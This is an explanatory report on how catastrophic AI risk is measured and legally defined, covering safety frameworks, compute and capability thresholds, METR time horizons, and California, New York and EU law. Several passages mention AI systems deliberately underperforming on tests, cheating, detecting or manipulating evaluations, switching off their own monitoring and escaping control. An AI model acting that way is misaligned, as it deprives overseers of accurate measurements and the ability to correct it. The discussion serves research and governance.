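This method improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and 90,000 questions is far fewer than users submit in a day. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* explains that the forecast will tend to be too low if users submit a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

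That paper proposes changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly divide a large pool of inputs into a small set that represents the test and a large one that represents real use. They measure how well the small set predicts the worst scores in the large one. This could reduce surprises from rare inputs in the pool, but the forecast could still be wrong if someone used an attack that nobody thought to include.

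### Harm that depends on more than one model

The harm a model causes also depends on society's defenses, so even a perfect test of the model would not measure it. Suppose two groups a year have the skill to make a biological weapon, and each has a 10% chance of obtaining the materials. A new model raises the number of skilled groups to four, but stricter checks by suppliers cut each group's chance to 1%. The expected number of skilled groups that obtain the materials falls from 0.2 to 0.04 a year, even though the new model is more dangerous. If suppliers relaxed their checks, the risk would rise without a change to the model.

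Other harms arise only when many models operate together. A few models support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault could disrupt all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share weaknesses. As with the two aircraft pumps, an analyst who treats the models as independent will underestimate the chance that they fail at the same time.

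Measuring only marginal risk can hide a gradual increase in total risk. Developers compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model, competitors' models or an earlier state of the world. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk may grow unnoticed when the point of comparison keeps moving. If ten successive models each raise total risk by 10%, every increase looks modest, but total risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level.

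The information needed to estimate these risks is also divided between AI developers and governments. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests. Leading developers also have models more capable than any they have released. Intelligence agencies may know more about who is seeking a weapon and what prevents them from getting one. A developer might estimate how much its model would help an attacker, and a government might estimate how many attackers there are, but neither could calculate the expected harm alone.

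Outside evaluators could combine some of this evidence, but those who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Developers worry that giving evaluators deeper access would expose trade secrets or make theft easier. Ziosi and colleagues find little agreement on how much access evaluators should have or what they should publish.

### Safety frameworks as measuring instruments

Companies have had to make decisions while these problems remain unsolved. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and respond to severe risks. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats such a framework as a measurement model, a tool from social science that connects something people cannot observe with things they can. For example, statisticians use evidence such as past convictions to estimate a person's risk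 of committing another crime, which they cannot observe directly.

Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, concentrates on the first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023. Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) based on observable evidence, including the model's capabilities, its results on specific tasks and the findings of red teams, testers who act as attackers. The levels rank models by risk but do not measure how much riskier one level is than the next, so nobody can use them to calculate expected harm.

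A good measure must be valid, meaning it captures what it claims to capture, and reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. Anthropic's levels would be invalid if a model placed at a low level posed a catastrophic risk, and unreliable if two competent evaluators placed the same model at different levels. Kasirzadeh identifies six challenges to the framework. By late 2025, developers had made progress on some of them but had fully resolved none, judging by the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares and the problems that Ziosi and colleagues list.

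| Challenge | Kasirzadeh's concern | Position by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Several models together | Models that are each below the limit may exceed it in combination | Largely open: developers mostly tested models separately and rarely added up different risks |
| Indirect causes | Counting only harm "directly caused" by a model leaves out, for example, a war that follows an AI arms race | Partly addressed: OpenAI's framework covered models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm |
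| Open-ended levels | Without a definition of the highest levels, developers can keep postponing the strictest measures | Mixed: OpenAI and Meta had a defined top level, but Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 and above |
| Unexplained numbers | Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for drawing the line at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Open: frameworks rarely used explicit numerical risk limits, and no established procedure existed for checking developers' decisions on acceptable risk |
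| Limits of red-teaming | Testers may be less inventive than real attackers, and passing a test does not guarantee safety | Partly addressed: some developers added safeguards when tests could not rule out danger |
| Accountability | A developer may place a dangerous model at too low a level | Largely open: outside checks on compliance were limited, and no standard audit existed |

Kasirzadeh recommends that developers of the most capable models bear the burden of showing that those models are safe. The response to the limits of red-teaming comes closest to this. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make weapons. They could do this without estimating the risk, and adding the safeguards did not produce an estimate.

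Kasirzadeh proposes three ways forward: revising the frameworks with a wider range of experts, adding new ones to cover the missing risks, and making the frameworks part of regulation. Experts from more fields would help define a catastrophe and might notice causes that engineers miss. Simulating how models interact is less certain to work. Kasirzadeh concedes that the results might not carry over to the real world and that nobody should rely on a simulator alone.

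### What official and expert bodies have concluded

Official and expert reviews support Guha and colleagues' remark about the missing standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed seven problems in measuring AI risk in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI:

- Software, hardware and data from other companies complicate measurement, especially when those companies use different methods.
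- New risks emerge that organizations must find and track.
- Experts have not agreed on reliable metrics.
- A risk may look different at different stages of a system's development and use.
- Laboratory results may differ from results in real settings.
- Some systems are too opaque for anyone to understand how they work.
- Comparing AI with human performance requires a baseline that is hard to establish.

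NIST's guidance covers all AI, from hiring software to chatbots, so few of these problems are specific to catastrophes. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. It is now revising the guidance.

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It reports that AI tests generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision. A test may reward skill at taking tests, its results may not apply outside the laboratory, or it may fail to capture an abstract quality such as deception. The paper concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It also discusses insurers' methods of calculating risk, which work well for losses with a clear monetary value but can miss risks that interact or arise from a whole system.

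The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability limits, whereas computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. It also finds a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks.

In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues published the most detailed of these reviews. They examined each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus (how to build sufficiently comprehensive risk models), a conflict with established risk management (how to add up different risks), and a failure to apply methods that experts already accept (companies' inconsistent rules for accepting risk). On their account, better science alone would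 not produce a common measure, because companies would also have to use the same rules for accepting risk.

These reviews agree closely, but they are not independent. Bengio chaired the international report and helped plan the Singapore statement, to which at least two of Ziosi's co-authors, Stephen Casper and Miro Plueckebaum, also contributed. The reviews' agreement is good evidence that AI safety specialists think no accepted measure exists, but weaker evidence about how soon one could exist.

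### What better data could change

The division of knowledge between companies and governments would be the easiest obstacle to reduce, since much of the information already exists. Companies could report their test results and safety problems to officials under rules that protect trade secrets. Consistent incident reports, combined with figures on how people use models, would give rates for common harms and show developers which uses their tests had missed. This would work less well for open models, because people can run them where no developer can monitor their use.

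Officials could also measure some of society's defenses directly, for instance by checking how many DNA suppliers fill suspicious orders. Controlled trials in which only one group uses a model could estimate how much the model helps with a task. The results would improve individual steps in a risk calculation, even if the full calculation remained uncertain.

More data would help less with attackers who adapt, because past success rates would describe methods they may have abandoned. Data about a model also becomes less useful when its developer changes the model. A company that replaced its model every six months would have to repeat its three million trials twice a year, and each new version might detect tests more easily. Interactions among models involve too many combinations to test in full. A hundred models can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, not counting the different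 ways people might use them together.

The missing record of catastrophes differs from the other gaps because only catastrophes could fill it. Analysts can study near misses and break a disaster into steps they can test separately, but the final probability will still depend partly on specialists' judgment, which may be unreliable.

Some disagreements would remain even if forecasts were perfect. A developer might know exactly how many deaths, thefts and privacy violations its model would cause and still need a way to combine them into one figure. That requires judging how many privacy violations are as bad as one death, which no number of incident reports can determine.

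## Can computing power or capability tests stand in for risk?

There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so lawmakers and companies use proxies that are easier to measure. Laws aimed at the most advanced models mostly rely on the amount of computing power used to train them, while companies' safety frameworks rely more on tests of what a model can do.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. For most language models, an analyst can estimate it from two figures, the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D), the words and parts of words in the training data. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. So:

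training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta published both figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An auditor can check this estimate against the hardware. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time, on chips that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second and ran at roughly 40% of that speed. Those figures give 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% more than the first estimate. The difference does not matter for Llama, but the two methods could put a model close to a legal limit on different sides of it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues pointed out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was no standardized method for measuring compute. The European Commission accepts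 either calculation in guidelines it issued later that year.

| Law | Limit, in operations | What a developer above the limit must do | Llama 3.1 (405 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about the training and the results of safety tests | Below |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the law presumes the model to have | Above |
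| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about the model and report serious incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework | Below |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers | Below |

Compute has practical advantages for legislators. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Officials do not have to judge what counts as dangerous, which was the difficulty Guha and colleagues saw in registration proposals. A high limit also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford training on this scale. And larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so compute has at least some connection to the risks lawmakers fear.

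### Where compute misleads

That connection weakens as training methods improve. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model after three years with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every general limit in the table. If halving took 14 months, the developer would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit but far below the American ones.

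Small models show the same effect. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored about 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, got almost the same score after about 7.5 × 10²² training operations, 34 times fewer. Microsoft acknowledged, however, that the smaller model could not store as many facts. Microsoft also trained it partly on text written by other models, and its operation count leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

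Developers and users can also use compute after training. California counts the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but none of the limits includes the compute users need to run the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated company network. Letting each agent use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its results by up to 59% with no change in training compute, and the testers saw no sign that the gains were leveling off.

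Defenders of compute limits usually argue that a limit is only a first filter, so it need not measure danger. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common initial metric for finding models that need further oversight and evaluation. The EU allows a developer whose model exceeds its compute limit to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the limit on other grounds, such as their number of users, and can change the limit itself.

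This defense works better for harmless large models than for dangerous small ones. Later tests can clear a large model that the filter flagged by mistake, although this takes some paperwork. A small model that the filter misses may never undergo those tests unless someone already suspects it is dangerous. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials have another source of information about them.

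### Abilities and outcomes

Capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, are closer to the danger. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which nine of twelve published safety policies had such thresholds. But companies word them differently, even for the same danger. The table compares their thresholds for cyberattacks:

| Framework | Condition | What it describes |
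|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model removes obstacles to larger-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | An ability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | An ability |
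| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An outcome |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | The company named the automation of sophisticated, destructive attacks as a concern but set no exact threshold | An ability, left undefined |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | – |

OpenAI can check its condition by testing a model on a realistic target. Google DeepMind also has to estimate how much harm would follow, and how much would have happened without generative AI. Its threshold is therefore closer to a risk threshold, but it requires measuring marginal risk, which is difficult. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but point out that one model could cross the first and not the second. This might happen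 if a developer built a model that could automate attacks but let only a few trusted defenders use it. Neither company gives a number for "severe scale" or "reasonably hardened" targets, so two assessors could apply the same wording and reach different conclusions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed since the version in that comparison. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, both defined by what a model can do. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon whose effects would be at least as bad as those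 of COVID-19. For the higher threshold, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI of 2023 as the baseline. Because this baseline is fixed, it avoids the moving point of comparison that Ziosi and colleagues warned about.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research can be met by either an ability or an outcome. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. In the company's example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally tripled in a year, a year's progress would be ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). The outcome is faster progress rather than deaths or damage, so this threshold is still a proxy for harm.

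Outsiders have already had trouble checking how much AI development is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's policy uses a somewhat different baseline, but with any baseline, a range that wide would not settle whether a twofold threshold had been crossed.

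A developer can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a careful company that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. The company also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and a law that simply required companies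 to respect their own thresholds would have changed in meaning each time.

### From a test score to a harm

A cybersecurity test described by Anterola and colleagues shows the large gap between ability and harm. An AI agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to take control of a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, each averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. None of the four earlier models in the comparison ever finished it.

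The two models look equal by their average of 22 steps, but Mythos Preview looks three times as dangerous by its number of complete attacks. Both conclusions are uncertain. Two successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true success rate. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed only three of ten attempts.

Even an exact success rate would describe the simulation rather than real attacks. Every agent starts from the same point of entry, so the test does not measure how often an agent could have broken in unaided. It also does not measure how many criminals would use the model, which organizations they would choose, how quickly defenders would respond or how much each successful attack would cost. The likely harm depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the model in-house, sells it to vetted customers or lets anyone download it, but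 the score is the same in each case. A regulator would need a separate estimate of each of these factors to turn the score into expected harm.

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless propose this test as a common minimum. Every company would add safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks was distinguishable from zero, at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and with the number of attempts set in advance. The main advantage of this trigger is that it doesn't require an estimate of harm. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success raises the lower end above zero, to about 0.3% for one success in ten attempts. One success would therefore still trigger the rule. A regulator who wanted to avoid that would have to require a minimum rate, such as 5%, and defend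 the choice.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known general measure of AI ability uses task length instead of raw scores. METR's researchers work out how long tasks take a skilled person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

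METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The organization pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six attempts at each task. Analysts fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, for a task that takes a person time t and a model with horizon h:

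chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 5% of the time on 152-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. A company that wants reliable work from the model cares about the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, while an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once may care more about the length at which it succeeds 5% of the time.

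A model's horizon does not measure how long it can work alone, and its success can vary widely among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

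METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, with the best models at about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, using a new set that includes much longer tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier rate, so a regulator who reviewed a capability limit once a year would be looking at very different models each time.

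AI capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best models had begun to complete nearly all of them, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This made the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on the old tasks were unreliable.

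Longer tasks are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's new task set relies largely on estimates of how long people would take. That makes the new horizons less certain than the old ones at the task lengths that now matter most.

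Work that requires judgment is harder still to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, calls them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

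Independent analysts trust the trend more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

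Ordinary work is a tougher test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the benchmark-based figures from a different capability index rather than from direct METR measurements. But results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggest that benchmarks overstate performance at ordinary work. Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the group's own capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

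A regulator cannot assume that a model has become ten times better at helping someone make a biological weapon because it can complete software tasks ten times as long. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Laboratory work cannot be checked as quickly.

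### Tests that stop giving information

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, had reached about 93% when Anterola and colleagues reviewed the available tests, so they excluded it. A saturated test can still identify weak models, but it cannot distinguish a model that barely masters the material from one far beyond it. If a company uses such a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it can no longer make that argument once the model passes, even if the model is still far from having the ability.

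Guha and colleagues described contamination, in which test questions leak into training data. This raises scores instead of hiding differences. Testers can keep questions secret or write new ones, but secret questions are harder for outsiders to inspect, and writing new ones takes time and money.

A dangerous model can look safe if it deliberately underperforms on capability tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5. The evaluators used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, although they found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the evaluation, which increased METR's confidence. Such checks depend on evaluators being able to read the model's reasoning and on the developer answering honestly. METR expected to need considerable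 further work as models improved, and Anthropic now warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

### What a regulator can infer

These weaknesses make a model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. Taking over a simulated network once shows that a model can do so under those conditions, even if later attempts fail. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it too few tokens, poor tools or a reason to hold back. Regulators can therefore be more confident in requiring safeguards after a success than in exempting a model from them after a failure.

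Officials can use compute to decide which developers to ask for information before any capability test exists. A compute limit works best when it is low enough to include some harmless models, and when officials can also examine smaller models that show signs of unusual ability. They can then use capability tests to decide which safeguards to require, provided that they fix the test version, token budget and number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could choose test conditions that keep its model's score below the level that triggers safeguards.

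Neither computing power nor a capability test gives the probability of a catastrophe. If a model's success rate on the simulated network rose from 20% to 60%, a regulator would have good reason to demand stronger protection but could not conclude that the risk had tripled. The risk might have risen less if defenders had used the same model to repair their systems, or more if the attack had become cheap enough for new groups to try.

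## How do laws define an AI catastrophe?

Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers, but legislators also have to define the disaster they want to prevent. In the United States, they usually define it by a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. The definition affects which dangers developers have to assess and report. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, it would also help determine when the government could block a model.

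### The harm each law counts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced the less demanding SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

| Law | Term | People | Money | How the harm must arise |
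|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; unsupervised acts that would be crimes if a person did them; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with the same weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or certain crimes; escape from control |
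| RAISE Act, as first passed | Critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | The same weapons; unsupervised crimes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Lowered to 50 | $1 billion | Adds loss of control |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale |

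*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Illinois and Massachusetts also set the casualty threshold in their bills at 50 people. It describes American legislators as moving from SB 1047's broad definition to a narrower one. The later laws are narrower in that they doubled the dollar threshold for damage and dropped SB 1047's open-ended category of other grave harms, which the legal blog Inside Global Tech describes. The casualty thresholds are harder to compare because SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, so lawyers could have argued over whether 20 deaths qualified.

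CSIS also contrasts the American figures with the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which includes the death of one person. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because the EU definition determines what developers must report after an incident, and California has a similar rule. Its SB 53 requires developers to report any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control over a frontier model or from theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

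### California's definition, phrase by phrase

Other states and Anthropic have copied SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will "materially contribute" to harm above either figure. The harm must come from a single incident and have one of three listed causes.

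The term "foreseeable" comes from negligence law, where it covers dangers that a reasonable person would have anticipated. It excludes little here. The act's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so a developer could hardly call those dangers unforeseeable.

SB 53 relies mainly on the word "material" to exclude remote risks, but legislators did not define it. They defined twelve other terms, including "deploy" and "property", but not "foreseeable", "serious injury" or "incident". A court might borrow from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. By that test, a small chance of a pandemic could be material even if an equal chance of 51 injuries was not. But SB 53 does not direct courts to use the test, and the test has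 no cut-off.

Under "materially contribute," the model need not be the only cause of the harm or even the main one, so a terrorist's own decision to attack would not automatically clear the developer. New York's first version set a stricter test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that test would exclude most terrorism, because any particular attack remains improbable even if a model makes it ten times as likely.

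The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so an explosion that killed 5 people and seriously injured 46 would exceed it. Summaries of the law often mention only deaths. For the financial figure, property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analyzed the bill shortly before it passed.

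The "single incident" requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to steal $10 million from each of 200 companies in unrelated thefts, the $2 billion total would not count. SB 1047 was broader on this point because it combined damage from related incidents, as Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*.

Finally, the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
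- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires both a large enough harm and a listed cause, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the casualty and money figures alongside these causes as if any one were enough. The definition therefore excludes some very large disasters. Suppose a hacker uses a model's advice at every step to shut down a power grid, and 500 people die. SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophe, because the model gave no help with a listed weapon, a person supervised the attack, and the model never escaped control. SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because it included models that gave precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 would also exclude an accidental error by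 a model that ran the grid, however many people it killed.

The law also excludes risks from information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI system that includes frontier models. This is a rough marginal-risk test. However, individual facts may be public even if nobody has assembled them into a usable plan, a problem that Guha and colleagues also met when they compared chatbots with Wikipedia.

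### One model, two lawyers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. In a trial, 10 of 40 people without laboratory training completed a set of harmless practice steps with the model's help, compared with 4 of 40 who had only a search engine. All the information the model gave them is published, but it is scattered across about 30 papers. The developer's specialists estimate that the release would raise the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. That is an expected 0.1 to 20 additional deaths a year.

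One lawyer advises the developer that this is a catastrophic risk. The lawyer argues that the danger was foreseeable because the developer tested for it, and that even a small chance of 10,000 deaths is material. The lawyer adds that the model did work that would otherwise have required a trained biologist, and that no other source offers the same facts in one place and answers follow-up questions. The Assembly committee's analysis supports this last argument by distinguishing a search engine that points to information from a model that can synthesize it and guide the user.

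A second lawyer disagrees, noting that 30 of the 40 participants failed even with the model, more than one would expect with an expert's help. Every fact was already public, so the exclusion applies even if the model made the facts easier to use by gathering them in one place. The low estimate of 1 in 100,000 is too remote to be material, and the developer has no good reason to prefer the high one. An attacker would also need materials and equipment that the model cannot supply, so the model's contribution would be minor.

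A larger trial might show how much the model helps beginners, but it could not settle how likely a risk must be before it is material, or whether 30 scattered papers are substantially similar to one clear set of instructions.

The two lawyers could also disagree about the money figure. Suppose a criminal uses the same model to run a ransomware campaign, locking hospitals' files and demanding payment. The criminal chooses the region and checks on progress once a day. Over three weeks the model attacks 40 hospitals and costs each $30 million, or $1.2 billion in all. The first lawyer would treat this as one campaign by a model that acted alone almost all the time. The second would count 40 incidents under a human supervisor, with little damage to property if much of the cost was lost income from canceled operations.

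These disagreements may seldom reach a court, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Two companies could each follow a different one of the two lawyers, publish opposite conclusions about similar models, and both comply.

### Severity without a probability

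SB 53 specifies how severe an event must be but, unlike the FAA's guidance on aircraft, sets no maximum probability for it. If one model had a 1-in-10 yearly chance of killing 60 people and another had a 1-in-a-million chance, the law's only basis for distinguishing them would be the word "material." The casualty threshold also applies to each accident separately, so a model that caused an accident with 40 deaths every month would kill 480 people a year without crossing it.

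The reporting rules have the same gap. Developers must report a model that, outside a test, deceives them to get around their controls, but only if it does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that finds an AI agent has switched off its own monitoring would have to judge whether the risk had risen materially, probably without a figure for the risk before or after.

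Legislators had a reasonable case for leaving the probability out. Nobody could have checked whether a model met a limit of, say, one in a million, and companies might have hired whichever consultants gave the lowest estimates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, describes that act as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A vague definition does less harm in a law that gathers information than in one that bans products. Even so, officials who compare two companies' reports will not know whether the companies meant the same thing by "material risk."

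### Europe's duty to estimate

The EU AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity, as engineers do. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or safety. The Act doesn't quantify "significant", so the number of deaths that would qualify is even less clear than under California law.

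The act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce these risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. The Code covers at least four risks: weapons of the kinds listed in the American laws, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. For each risk, a company that has signed the Code gathers general information, such as past incidents and expert opinion, and tests its AI model. It then builds a risk model of how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity.

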